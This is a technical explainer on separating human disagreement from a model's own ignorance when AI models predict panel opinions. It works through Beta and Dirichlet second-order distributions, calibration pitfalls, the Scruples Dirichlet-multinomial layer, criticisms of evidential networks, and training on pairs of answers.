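# Disagreement among panelists and a simulator's own uncertainty

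## What a 50% prediction about a panel can mean

A model that predicts human judgments can be uncertain because people disagree with one another or because it has too little information about what they think. Statisticians call the disagreement aleatoric uncertainty ("relating to chance") and the model's ignorance epistemic uncertainty ("relating to knowledge").

AI developers encounter the difference between disagreement and uncertainty when they ask a panel of the public to judge questions that have no agreed answer, then use a model to predict the panel's verdict on further questions. Suppose the model predicts that 50% would approve. People may be evenly divided, in which case asking more of them will change the estimate little. But the model may also predict 50% because it has little information about people's views, and asking even ten people could then improve the estimate considerably.

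### Panels and the models that extend them

Whether a chatbot should write a crude joke about a politician can't be checked like arithmetic, and a company that decides such questions alone imposes its staff's views on everyone who uses the product. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that questions of AI ethics are inherently subjective, and that fair collective decision-making should therefore determine which values a system follows.

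OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes such a panel. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each person 5 to 20 prompts on which good behaviour is a matter of opinion. Participants ranked four possible responses to each prompt and gave their reasons. This produced at most about 20,000 rankings, but one stage of the project needed hundreds of thousands, so OpenAI had a language model produce those by applying the company's written rules. A simulator does a related job by predicting how the panelists, or the population they represent, would have answered.

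Some simulators try to predict one person's answer. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) gave language models a real respondent's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had them fill in a different one as that person. Other simulators try to predict the opinion distribution, the true share of the population that would give each answer. A developer can estimate it by simulating many people and counting their answers, or by asking the model for the percentages directly. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares the two methods, and *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) tries both on the same models. A classifier trained on majority labels predicts only the majority answer.

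The meaning of a percentage depends on what is being predicted. Suppose 60% of a large population approves of something and a simulator has this exactly right. Its probability that a randomly drawn person approves is 60%, while its probability that the majority approves is 100%. Both could appear on a screen as "approve" followed by a percentage. In the examples below, the prediction is always the probability that a randomly drawn panelist approves.

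### Three questions with the same prediction

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the distinction with a coin toss and an unfamiliar word. Before a fair coin lands, heads and tails are equally likely, and further study won't improve the prediction. Someone who speaks no Swahili may also give equal odds to "head" and "tail" as the meaning of *kichwa*, but they could find the answer in a dictionary.

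For a panel, the quantity to find is θ, the share of the population that approves. Disagreement is the spread of answers that a given θ implies. It is greatest when θ is one half and zero when θ is 0 or 1, and better knowledge of the population does not reduce it. Ignorance is uncertainty about θ itself, and more human answers reduce it. A simulator can express ignorance only with a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, called a second-order distribution.

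The Beta family is the usual choice of distribution for yes/no questions. Beta(1,1) treats every approval share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Each approving answer then adds one to the first number, and each disapproving answer adds one to the second. A simulator that began with no information, at Beta(1,1), and received 499 answers of each kind would end at Beta(500,500).

People have argued about the *split* question for years, and pollsters have asked it often. The simulator's second-order distribution is Beta(500,500), under which the share of approvers is almost certainly between 47% and 53%.

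The *unanimous* question depends on the meaning of a slang word missing from the simulator's training data. The word names either a harmless pastime or a cruel one, and either way all the panelists will give the same verdict. The simulator assigns a probability of 50% to each of θ = 0 and θ = 1.

On the *unknown* question, about a practice that no survey has touched, any share is equally likely: Beta(1,1).

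The average of θ is one half in all three cases, so the simulator predicts 50% each time. A single predicted distribution keeps only that average. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same observation about coins. A coin known to be fair and a coin of wholly unknown bias both get a one-half probability of heads, because averaging over the possible biases hides the ignorance about them.

The difference reappears when the forecast covers several people. Of 100 panelists, probably between 40 and 60 will approve on the split question, and either none or all will on the unanimous question. On the unknown question, every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on engineering risk, warn that ignorance can make separate events statistically dependent, as happens here. One approval on the unknown question raises the probability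 that the next panelist approves from 50% to 67%, while one on the split question raises it by only 0.05 percentage points.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Entropy puts numbers on this. For a yes/no question where a share θ approves, the entropy in bits is

H(θ) = −θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ).

It equals 1 bit at an even split, 0.47 bits when nine people in ten agree, and 0 when everyone does. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out the identity that most researchers use to separate the two components:

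H(E[θ]) = E[H(θ)] + I(y; θ).

The left side is total uncertainty, the entropy of the average prediction. E[H(θ)] is the entropy averaged over all the shares the simulator treats as possible, and it measures disagreement. I(y; θ) is the mutual information between θ and y, one further human answer. It measures ignorance as the average amount by which learning the true share would reduce uncertainty about that answer. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) uses the same identity to choose which items experts should label.

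Total uncertainty is 1 bit on each of the three questions. On the split question, every plausible share is within a few points of one half, where entropy is just below 1 bit, so the average entropy is about 0.999 bits and ignorance accounts for the other 0.001. On the unanimous question, H(0) and H(1) are both zero, so ignorance accounts for the whole bit. On the unknown question, the average of H(θ) over all shares from 0 to 1 is 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits, and ignorance accounts for the other 0.28.

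| Question | Second-order distribution | Disagreement (bits) | Ignorance (bits) | Prediction after ten human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Beta(500,500) | 0.999 | 0.001 | 50.2% if seven approve |
| Unanimous | 0% or 100%, half a chance each | 0 | 1 | 0% or 100% |
| Unknown | Beta(1,1) | 0.72 | 0.28 | 67% if seven approve |

On the split question, even ten approvals out of ten would raise the prediction only to 50.5%. On the unanimous question, the first answer moves the prediction to 0% or 100%, so paying for the other nine is a waste of money. A seven-to-three result would show that the simulator was wrong about unanimity, since it had given that result a probability of zero. On the unknown question, seven approvals out of ten turn Beta(1,1) into Beta(8,4), which raises the prediction to 67% and reduces ignorance to about 0.06 bits.

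If the unknown question gets five approvals and five disapprovals, the prediction stays at exactly 50% and total uncertainty stays at exactly 1 bit. But the ten answers have reduced ignorance from 0.28 to 0.06 bits and raised the disagreement term from 0.72 to 0.94. The simulator started with no information and now has fair evidence that the public is divided. A developer who watched only the prediction and total uncertainty would miss this change.

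That rise shows that the original 0.72 was an average over everything from unanimity to an even split, made before any evidence had come in, rather than a finding that people disagree. Wimmer and colleagues emphasize that the estimate of disagreement depends on how much the predictor knows, so the two terms are less separate than writing them as a sum suggests.

They also object to mutual information as a measure of ignorance because, in their view, it measures conflict between hypotheses. It reaches its maximum on the unanimous question, where the simulator has ruled out every share except two, but is only 0.28 on the unknown question, where the simulator has ruled out nothing. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* notes that in the same two-point case, a definition based on how many possibilities remain open would put ignorance close to zero. Variance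 has the same problem as mutual information, since it attributes all the uncertainty on the unanimous question to ignorance, but only a third of it on the unknown one.

Mutual information still seems the better choice for work with panels, because the practical issue is usually whether to ask somebody, and on the unanimous question you learn a lot from one answer. But mutual information isn't a general score of how little a simulator knows.

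The larger worry is that trained models may not be able to supply the two terms at all. In a comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues, reported in ICLR Blogposts, each of twelve estimation methods ranked inputs in nearly the same order by disagreement as by ignorance, with correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) explains part of the difficulty. The mutual information term is the model's own estimate of how far its uncertainty would fall with unlimited data. That estimate depends on the model's predictions of what those data would look like, which are worst when the model has seen little data. The arithmetic for the three questions is exact only because the second-order distributions are stipulated.

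### Chance of being right, or share of people

Even before anyone decomposes uncertainty, it can be unclear what a predicted probability means. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) finds two readings in research on language models. Some researchers take a probability of 70% as the chance that the model's chosen answer is right, while others take it as the share of people who would choose that answer. The standard explanation of calibration, that events given a 70% probability should happen 70% of the time, fits both readings, because the "event" can be the model answering correctly or a person choosing a label.

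Baan and colleagues want both kinds of information but think one distribution cannot represent both. They would use the predicted distribution only for variation among people and add a separate mechanism to indicate when the model is likely to be wrong. They point out that ordinary training provides no such mechanism, because it produces a single best-fitting set of predictions with no estimate of how far off they might be.

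They match the chance-of-being-right reading to ignorance and the share-of-people reading to disagreement, which is slightly too simple. On the split question, a simulator with perfect knowledge of the population would still be wrong about a randomly drawn panelist half the time. The chance of being right about one person therefore reflects total uncertainty, both ignorance and disagreement. It isolates ignorance only when the right answer is itself a fact about the population, such as the share who approve.

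Calibration scores are even more misleading when researchers check predictions against the majority label. Suppose 60% of people approve on each of 100 questions, and a simulator predicts exactly 60% every time. The majority label is "approve" on all 100, so the simulator's top answer is always correct while its stated confidence is 60%. By the usual measure, it is underconfident by 40 points. Correcting this would push every prediction to 100%, which would leave out the 40% of people who disapprove.

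Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed the effect on real data in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. They used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people label each pair of sentences according to whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The dataset's makers had picked pairs on which earlier annotators were divided. Baan and colleagues scored an oracle that reports the recorded vote shares, which no model could improve on. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model with no access to the votes, got a supposedly better score of 0.14.

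A standard correction that rescales a model's confidence then reduced RoBERTa's error to 0.03. But the average distance between the model's predictions and the actual vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the correction made some of the best individual predictions worse. A developer who looked only at the first measure would conclude that the problem was solved.

Checking predictions against individual panelists' answers avoids the absurd result for the oracle, but it cannot reveal a simulator's ignorance. Suppose the panel is unanimous on each of 100 questions, with everyone approving on half of them and nobody approving on the rest. A simulator that predicts 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, because if one panelist is drawn per question, 50 will approve. It would be just as well calibrated on 100 questions that each split the panel evenly.

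Baan and colleagues propose comparing the prediction with the human distribution question by question, which distinguishes the cases. If the simulator's second-order distributions are sound, its 50% prediction will miss the true share by about 1 point on a split question, by 25 points on average on an unknown one, and by 50 points on a unanimous one. This comparison works only if someone has already asked enough people to know the true share.

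### A panel is a sample

A real panel also only estimates the opinion distribution, and a precise estimate takes many people. If a population is evenly divided and a developer asks 50 people at random, the standard error of the share who approve is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, so results anywhere from 36% to 64% would be unsurprising. Halving the standard error would take four times as many people, or 200.

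This error is a form of ignorance, since collecting more answers shrinks it, but it is easy to mistake for knowledge about disagreement. A developer who records 58% approval from 50 people and trains a simulator to reproduce 58% has included sampling error in the target. Even a unanimous panel of 50 is consistent with nearly 6% of the wider population disagreeing. Lail reports that on ChaosNLI, two sets of 50 labels for the same item differ by 0.158 on average, summing the gaps over the three possible answers.

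Majority labels make the error harder to see. If 60% of a population approves, a panel of 50 will have a disapproving majority about 6% of the time, and a panel of five nearly a third of the time. If the population is evenly divided, either majority is equally likely, whatever the size of the panel.

The 7-point figure also assumes a random sample. OpenAI's participants had to read English, and the company acknowledges that this and its other entry criteria introduced selection bias. Recruiting another thousand people under the same criteria would not reduce that bias, but recruiting people who don't read English might. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can say how reducible an uncertainty is without specifying which data they would gather.

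### Is disagreement really irreducible?

Several of these writers doubt that the line between disagreement and ignorance is fixed. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty aleatory when the person building the model sees no prospect of reducing it, so the label depends partly on that person's plans. Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, say that reducibility depends heavily on how one defines knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a geometric example in which two classes of points overlap when the learner has one measurement of each point but separate cleanly when it has two.

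The objection applies to panels. Suppose a population is evenly divided between approval and disapproval, and half of its members are under forty. Of those under forty, 90% approve, and of the rest, 90% disapprove. The uncertainty about a panelist's answer is 1 bit if their age is unknown and 0.47 bits if it is known. More than half of what looked like irreducible disagreement was therefore missing information about who was answering, which a simulated jury built from models of individual people uses.

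Details of the question can have the same effect. People may split over whether an assistant should reveal a secret because some of them imagine a surprise party and others a crime. ICLR Blogposts points out that a chatbot can ask a follow-up question, which can reduce uncertainty that had looked aleatoric. Some of the spread may also come from inconsistent labeling, such as careless clicking, rather than from differences of opinion. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates what annotators believe the right label is from how consistently they express that belief.

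All of this is correct, so disagreement is irreducible only relative to a stated population, question wording and set of facts about the person answering. With those fixed, the distinction is better defined for panels than in much of machine learning, because a developer with enough money could measure the opinion distribution by asking everyone in the population. Learning everyone's age improves predictions about individuals but leaves the population as divided as before, so a developer choosing one default behaviour for all of them still faces an even split.

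Bickford Smith and colleagues would go further and retire the two terms. They prefer to start from the decision, the consequences of getting it wrong and the data one could collect, and to ask how much those data would be expected to help. For a developer deciding whether to consult more people, that is the same calculation, provided that the additional people come from the population in question.

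Adding facts about the panelist can also increase epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that extra features tend to do this while reducing aleatoric uncertainty, because the model has more to learn from the same data. If a panel of 50 is divided by age and sex into ten groups of five, the standard error for a group whose answers are evenly split is 22 percentage points, compared with 7 for an evenly split panel of 50.

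## Scruples, a predictor of moral verdicts with a separate measure of its own doubt

The split, unanimous and unknown questions came with their second-order distributions, but a working simulator has to produce one from the text of a question. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) tried this for moral judgments in *SCRUPLES* by changing the last layer of a standard language model.

### Stories, verdicts and dilemmas

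The data come from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did or might do and ask whether they are in the wrong. Other users reply with one of five verdicts: the poster is in the wrong, the other person is, everybody is, nobody is, or the story needs more information. Lourie and colleagues collected 32,766 of these stories, which they call anecdotes, and 626,714 verdicts. About 54% of the verdicts blame the other person and 30% the poster. The median story has eight verdicts, but some have thousands.

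In one story, the author shut the door in a salesperson's face, and all seven people who judged the story sided with the author. A story about keeping quiet while a friend cheats on his wife drew seven verdicts against the author and eight against the other party. Lourie and colleagues also list a story about not tipping on takeaway orders as "divisive" because its voters split three to two. Five votes are weak evidence of division, since five voters drawn from a population divided 80 to 20 would split three to two about a quarter of the time.

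A second dataset contains 10,000 pairs of short actions taken from the anecdotes. Lourie and colleagues call each pair a dilemma. Five paid workers judged which action in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, all five judged it less ethical to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

The Reddit voters are a flawed panel. They selected themselves, and they could read other people's verdicts before writing their own. Software extracted the verdicts from free text and sometimes misread them, and these errors look the same as disagreement in the final counts.

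### Turning activations into pseudo-counts

A neural classifier usually ends in a softmax. The network computes a number z for each possible answer, called an activation, and the softmax converts the activations into probabilities:

p_j = e^(z_j) / Σ_k e^(z_k).

Lourie and colleagues point out that a softmax output of 0.5 can mean either a 50% chance that everyone picks the answer (the unanimous question) or certainty that half of people pick it (the split question).

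The Scruples layer exponentiates each activation, α_j = e^(z_j), as a softmax does, but does not divide by the sum. The α values become the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two answers. They act as pseudo-counts because updating on real votes adds the vote counts to them, as it does to the two parameters of a Beta distribution.

To train the network, Lourie and colleagues need the probability that these pseudo-counts give to the votes a story actually received. Call the sum of the pseudo-counts S. The first vote goes to answer j with probability α_j / S. That vote adds one to α_j and one to S, so the next vote goes to the same answer with probability (α_j + 1) / (S + 1). Multiplying through all N votes, of which Y_j went to answer j, gives

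P(Y) = M × ∏_j [α_j (α_j + 1) … (α_j + Y_j − 1)] / [S (S + 1) … (S + N − 1)].

An answer with no votes contributes a factor of 1. M is the number of orders in which the votes could have arrived, and the network's output does not affect it. Statisticians call the whole expression the Dirichlet-multinomial likelihood, and training minimizes its negative logarithm.

The mean of the Dirichlet distribution is α_j / S, which is exactly the softmax formula. The new layer therefore makes the same kind of point prediction as the old one, and all the extra information is in S. Adding the same constant to every activation leaves a softmax unchanged but multiplies every α_j, and therefore S, by the same factor, so the new layer uses the one quantity that a softmax discards. Lourie and colleagues only had to change one line of code and use labels that record vote counts instead of majorities.

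Take two outputs for a yes/no question, (1,1) and (50,50):

| | Output (1,1) | Output (50,50) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted approval | 50% | 50% |
| Standard deviation of the approval share | 29 points | 5 points |
| Ignorance | 0.28 bits | 0.007 bits |
| Probability that one vote is an approval | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of five approvals in ten votes | 9.1% | 23.5% |
| Probability of ten approvals in ten votes | 9.1% | 0.15% |

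The total also determines how far new votes should move the prediction. Seven approvals in ten votes raise the (1,1) prediction to 67% but the (50,50) prediction only to 52%. Lail uses the same likelihood to fit how much trust to place in an automated judge's prediction. If the total is wrong, a developer who combines the model's output with fresh human answers will give one or the other too much weight.

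### Why one vote per question is not enough

With a single vote, the likelihood reduces to α_j / S. The outputs (1,1), (50,50) and (5000,5000) all assign approval a probability of one half, so they have the same training loss, and the data provide no basis for choosing one total S over another.

More stories don't help if each still has only one vote. As in the calibration example, about half the votes will be approvals whether people split evenly on every story or unanimously approve half the stories and unanimously disapprove of the rest. If the network can't use the text to tell the stories apart, its best prediction is 50% for all of them.

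Ten votes per story are enough to tell the two batches apart. In the first batch, most stories split near five to five, which favours an output whose two numbers have a large total. In the second, every story gets either ten approvals or none. The output (50,50) gives ten approvals a probability of 0.15%, while (0.01,0.01), which puts nearly all its weight close to 0% and 100%, gives them 49%. Each question needs at least two votes, because a single vote can't show whether people agree.

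*Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) observed that standard training leaves the total undetermined. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proved this for the Dirichlet case and showed the effect in practice by training 40 networks on the same 1,000 synthetic examples, each with one yes/no label. Only the random starting weights differed between runs, yet the pseudo-counts varied widely.

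Soft labels have the same gap, because they record a 70% share identically whether it came from 10 people or 1,000. Wang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition*, give an example with votes of 1, 2 and 7 for three answers. A soft-label loss is the same for pseudo-counts of (1,2,7) and (10,20,70), but the Dirichlet-multinomial loss is 2.89 for the first and 2.23 for the second.

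Scruples has several votes for most stories and at least five for every dilemma, so its training data do contain information about the total.

### How well the predictions did

Lourie and colleagues scored their models mainly by cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each verdict people reached. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives each of the five verdicts a probability of 20% scores 1.609.

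Even a perfect model would score above zero, because people disagree. The best possible score is that of an oracle that has every story's opinion distribution but no information about which people happened to vote. Nobody knows those distributions, so Lourie and colleagues estimate the oracle's score from the votes, with a method they call BEST. They first fit one Dirichlet distribution to the vote counts of all the stories combined. Adding a story's own votes to the fitted pseudo-counts gives a range of plausible opinion distributions for that story. They draw one distribution for each story, score the draws as predictions of the recorded votes, and average the result over thousands of repetitions.

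In simulations resembling the anecdotes, BEST's estimate was within 0.1% of the oracle's true cross-entropy. With only three votes per item, the error was 1.1%. Both BEST and the simulations assume that people vote independently. If early comments on Reddit sway later ones, the votes will be more lopsided than people's independent opinions, and BEST will set a target that is too hard to reach from the story alone.

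BEST estimates an oracle's cross-entropy on the anecdotes' test set at 0.742. An oracle's expected cross-entropy is the average entropy of the opinion distributions, so this number estimates disagreement, in natural-log units instead of bits. If a model scores higher, the difference comes from its errors in predicting how opinions are split.

RoBERTa with a softmax, trained on majority labels, scored 1.046. The Dirichlet layer lowered this to 1.030, closing about 5% of the gap to the oracle. BERT, an older language model, improved from 1.086 to 1.063. On the dilemmas, where a coin flip scores 0.693 and the oracle an estimated 0.498, RoBERTa improved from 0.577 to 0.566.

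These comparisons changed two things at once, since the Dirichlet models had a new output layer and also learned from all the votes instead of the majority. A controlled comparison on the development set, the data reserved for tuning, separates the two:

| Training target | Anecdotes, BERT | Anecdotes, RoBERTa | Dilemmas, BERT | Dilemmas, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1.081 | 1.043 | 0.604 | 0.578 |
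| Soft label | 1.053 | 1.027 | 0.594 | 0.570 |
| Every vote as its own example | 1.074 | 1.045 | 0.598 | 0.570 |
| Dirichlet-multinomial | 1.059 | 1.027 | 0.595 | 0.570 |

Soft labels match or beat the Dirichlet layer in every column, even though they use an ordinary softmax, which cannot represent ignorance. The improvement over majority labels therefore seems to come from using everyone's votes. Lourie and colleagues call soft labels and the Dirichlet layer comparable. They suspect that treating every vote as its own example did badly on the anecdotes because a few heavily discussed stories dominated.

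### Whether the total measures ignorance

Lourie and colleagues conclude that their layer separates the model's uncertainty from the controversy over a norm. The layer can represent both, but the scores can't show whether the total of its outputs reflects the model's uncertainty. Cross-entropy depends only on the average prediction, so a network that answered (1,1) everywhere would get the same score as one that answered (50,50) everywhere.

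A direct test would sort the test stories by their predicted totals and check whether the average prediction is closer to the true shares where the total is high. The main experiments did not include this test. Lourie and colleagues had 1,000 more people label 20 of the dilemmas, enough to estimate each opinion distribution to within a percentage point or two. They used those answers to examine whether a few underlying traits might explain the disagreement, but a simple model of such traits explained little of it. The answers could also have been used for a first version of the direct test, though 20 dilemmas is a small sample.

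Wang and colleagues come closer to a test. They used the same likelihood to train a model on short video clips, in which ten people had each named the facial expression they saw. As with Scruples, the model hardly differed from a version trained on vote shares alone, either in accuracy or in distance from the human vote shares. But the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.052 to 0.036, so the count-based loss did improve calibration.

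Wang and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew the true totals. The rank correlation between the fitted and true totals was only 0.20 with five votes per clip and 0.41 with twenty. In Scruples, the median anecdote has eight votes and a training dilemma has five. A network that pools many similar stories might do better, but these figures give little reason to trust the total for any one story. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the total measures disagreement alone or missing evidence alone, because a noisy clip or a badly fitting model can also lower it. They trained a separate output to predict disagreement, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the entropy of the votes on unseen clips.

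### The dispute over evidential networks

Researchers call networks that output Dirichlet parameters "evidential" and usually train them with one label per item. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, showed that a popular way of training them rewards false certainty. The loss they criticize draws possible answer distributions from the network's Dirichlet, scores each one against the label and averages the scores. For the usual loss functions, a spread of distributions scores worse on average than their mean, so the network does best by putting all its weight on one distribution, however little data it has. After five heads in ten coin tosses, the best output under this loss is (c, c) with c growing without limit, which expresses certainty that the coin is fair.

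Developers prevent this collapse by adding a penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution. But the weight of the penalty determines the network's uncertainty estimate. Bengs and colleagues fitted second-order distributions to ten tosses of a fair coin and measured their spread on a scale from 0, for certainty, to 9.97, for the uniform distribution. A weight of 0.00001 gave a spread of 0, a weight of 0.1 gave 7.4, and a weight of 10 gave 9.96. The results were much the same for a coin that lands heads 5% of the time.

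The collapse argument does not apply to Scruples, because its loss scores all of a story's votes together, and an output such as (5000,5000) gets a high loss whenever the votes split ten to nothing. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), by Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, raises a broader problem that is harder to dismiss. Accurate probabilities minimize the expected value of some ordinary loss functions, so training on those losses rewards accurate estimates of θ. The paper concludes that there seems to be no loss function that does the same for a learner's uncertainty about its own probabilities.

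With several votes per story, the likelihood favours a large total in the Scruples layer where the predicted shares match the votes on similar stories, and a small one where those votes scatter. The total therefore reflects how much opinion varies among stories that the network treats as similar. This variation creates real uncertainty about the story at hand, which asking people about that story would reduce. The total can reveal a unanimous question if the training data contain enough similar ones.

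Scruples's measure of doubt does not cover the possibility that the network has learned the wrong pseudo-counts because it saw too few relevant stories. The hard case is a question that resembles no training story. Training on the votes has never penalized the network for a large total there, so the output could be (50,50) as easily as (1,1).

Defenders of evidential networks now largely accept this limit. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) interpret the pseudo-counts as a Bayesian update and argue that they measure "distributional" uncertainty, or uncertainty about the answer probabilities for one input once the network's weights are fixed. These networks leave out the separate uncertainty about the weights themselves. As images were progressively corrupted, the paper's measure changed differently from the disagreement among separately trained networks,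 a common estimate of uncertainty about the weights.

Liu and colleagues also concede that the reported uncertainty need not vanish with unlimited data. Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, count this as a defect. It may not be one for a panel, because even a network trained on every story ever posted could not always predict from the text how people will divide, and it should report that uncertainty.

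*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) argues that the Bayesian reading lacks a rigorous justification and notes that the reported uncertainty can even rise with more data. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a paper on predicting what search engine users will click, accepts the criticism in theory but defends the method as a practical heuristic.

Jürgens and colleagues think evidential networks do well in practice because most applications need only to rank inputs by uncertainty. A developer who can put 100 stories to real people could use the Scruples total this way and choose the 100 stories with the lowest totals, provided that someone first checks that low totals go with large errors. A rule such as "ask people whenever the total is below 10" also requires the totals themselves to be accurate. Shen and colleagues recommend adding an estimate of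 uncertainty about the network's weights, which takes more computation. For Scruples, that could mean training several copies of the network and treating a story as unfamiliar when their pseudo-counts differ widely.

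## Learning from two panelists' answers to the same question

It takes at least two answers to a question to see whether people agree. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) showed in *Experts Don't Cheat* that two answers per question are also enough to teach a model how far its prediction is likely to be from the true opinion distribution.

Johnson and colleagues train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question. The model predicts the first answer from the question alone, then receives that answer before predicting the second. They call this cheating and compare it to peeking at someone else's paper, which doesn't help a student who knows the material. Similarly, if the model has the opinion distribution right, the first panelist's answer can't improve its prediction for the second, because the two answered independently. If the first answer changes the prediction, the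 model was missing something about the population.

After training, the developer reads the model's probability of approval, tells the model that one panelist approved, and reads the probability again, without anyone having to supply a first answer.

### The variance of an unknown share

If a share θ of the population approves, two panelists drawn at random both approve with probability θ². A simulator that is unsure of θ should therefore give "both yes" the average of θ² over the shares it treats as possible, and "yes" the average of θ. Subtracting the square of the second number from the first gives the variance of the unknown share:

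Var(θ) = P(both yes) − P(yes)².

This equals P(yes) times the rise in the prediction after one approval. The three example questions now give different results:

| Question | P(yes) | P(yes) after one approval | P(both yes) | Variance of the share | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 50% | 50.05% | 25.02% | 0.00025 | 1.6 points |
| Unanimous | 50% | 100% | 50% | 0.25 | 50 points |
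| Unknown | 50% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0.083 (1/12) | 29 points |

Pairs of answers also measure disagreement. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) divides the total variance of one answer, P(yes) × (1 − P(yes)), into the average of θ(1 − θ) and the variance of θ. The first part is half the probability that two panelists give different answers. That probability is about 50% on the split question, zero on the unanimous question and 33% on the unknown one.

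For yes/no questions, the Scruples layer trained on two votes per question would be equivalent to a pair predictor. Its two pseudo-counts determine P(yes) and P(both yes), and they can produce any combination of the two that implies some ignorance. With more than two possible answers, the methods differ because a Dirichlet distribution has a single total pseudo-count for all the answers, while a pair predictor has a probability for every combination of two answers and can represent different levels of certainty about different answers.

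### What good cheating guarantees

A model is calibrated on pairs if, among the questions where it gives "both yes" a 30% chance, two panelists both approve 30% of the time, and likewise for the other combinations. Second-order calibration concerns the distribution of opinion on each question. Among all questions for which the model gives the same output, the average approval share must equal the model's prediction, and the variance of the shares must equal the variance it reports.

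Johnson and colleagues proved that these two properties are equivalent: a model that cheats exactly as much as it should is second-order calibrated, and vice versa. The theorem is useful because a developer can observe pairs of answers but almost never observes θ. It also avoids much of the objection that no loss function rewards a learner for honestly reporting its own uncertainty. How much opinion varies among similar questions is a fact about the population, and pairs of answers are evidence of it.

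If the model is calibrated on pairs, the true share θ lies within √(Var(θ) / 0.05) of the prediction for at least 95% of questions. On the split question this interval is 7 points either way, about twice as wide as necessary, because the formula holds for a second-order distribution of any shape. On the unknown question it is 129 points either way, which covers every possible share. An interval of 10 points either way requires a standard deviation of 2.2 points or less, so these intervals are informative only when the simulator's uncertainty about the share is already small.

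A second kind of interval, for yes/no questions, doesn't require the model to be calibrated. The developer sets aside some questions with two answers each, codes approval as 1 and disapproval as 0, and subtracts the prediction from both answers. Because the answers are independent, the product of the two differences equals, on average, the squared error of the predicted share. A single product is nearly meaningless, but the average over many questions shows how large the model's errors are, even though no one has measured θ for any question. Johnson and colleagues use these products to widen the intervals until they cover the true share at the stated rate. They explain that this is impossible with one answer per question, because Barber proved in 2020 that any valid interval would then usually have to include 0% or 100%.

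The same products would allow the direct test that Scruples lacked, because each of its dilemmas has five votes.

Checking variances this way takes a lot of data. Ciosek and colleagues show that the error in measuring second-order calibration falls roughly with the square root of the number of answer pairs, so halving the error takes about four times as many pairs. They also show that no method can do much better. They first add a little random noise to the model's outputs, because without some smoothing the estimate may never converge. They then replace the reported mean and variance with values fitted to the pairs. This correction would work for any simulator that reports both numbers.

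### Ambiguous images, digits of pi and a frozen lake

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images, each labeled by at least 50 people as one of ten classes such as "truck" or "deer". They trained a network on two randomly chosen labels per image, then compared its estimated variance with its actual squared error on 5,000 other images. The main alternative they tested was an ensemble of eight separately trained networks, which measures ignorance by how much the networks' predictions differ.

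They also altered the task in two ways. Dividing each class at random into three new ones adds disagreement that a network can easily learn. Scrambling the pixels in the middle of every image in the same way makes the images harder for the network to classify but doesn't change the human labels, so it adds only to the network's own uncertainty.

| Version of the task | Pair-trained network: reported | Actual | Ensemble: reported | Actual |
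|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| Extra classes | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.007 | 0.027 |
| Scrambled | 0.280 | 0.286 | 0.028 | 0.289 |
| Both changes | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.014 | 0.148 |

The pair-trained network's reported variance rose fivefold with scrambling but did not rise with the extra classes, as a measure of ignorance should. The ensemble underestimated its errors every time, by a factor of ten on the scrambled images, because its eight networks failed in similar ways and so agreed with one another. A network that treated all spread as ignorance overestimated its error with extra classes, reporting 0.574 when the actual error was 0.034. A standard one-label evidential network reported 0.053 on the original task, where its actual error was 0.430. Pair training did not reduce accuracy, since the pair-trained network and the ensemble both classified 94.9% of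 the original images correctly.

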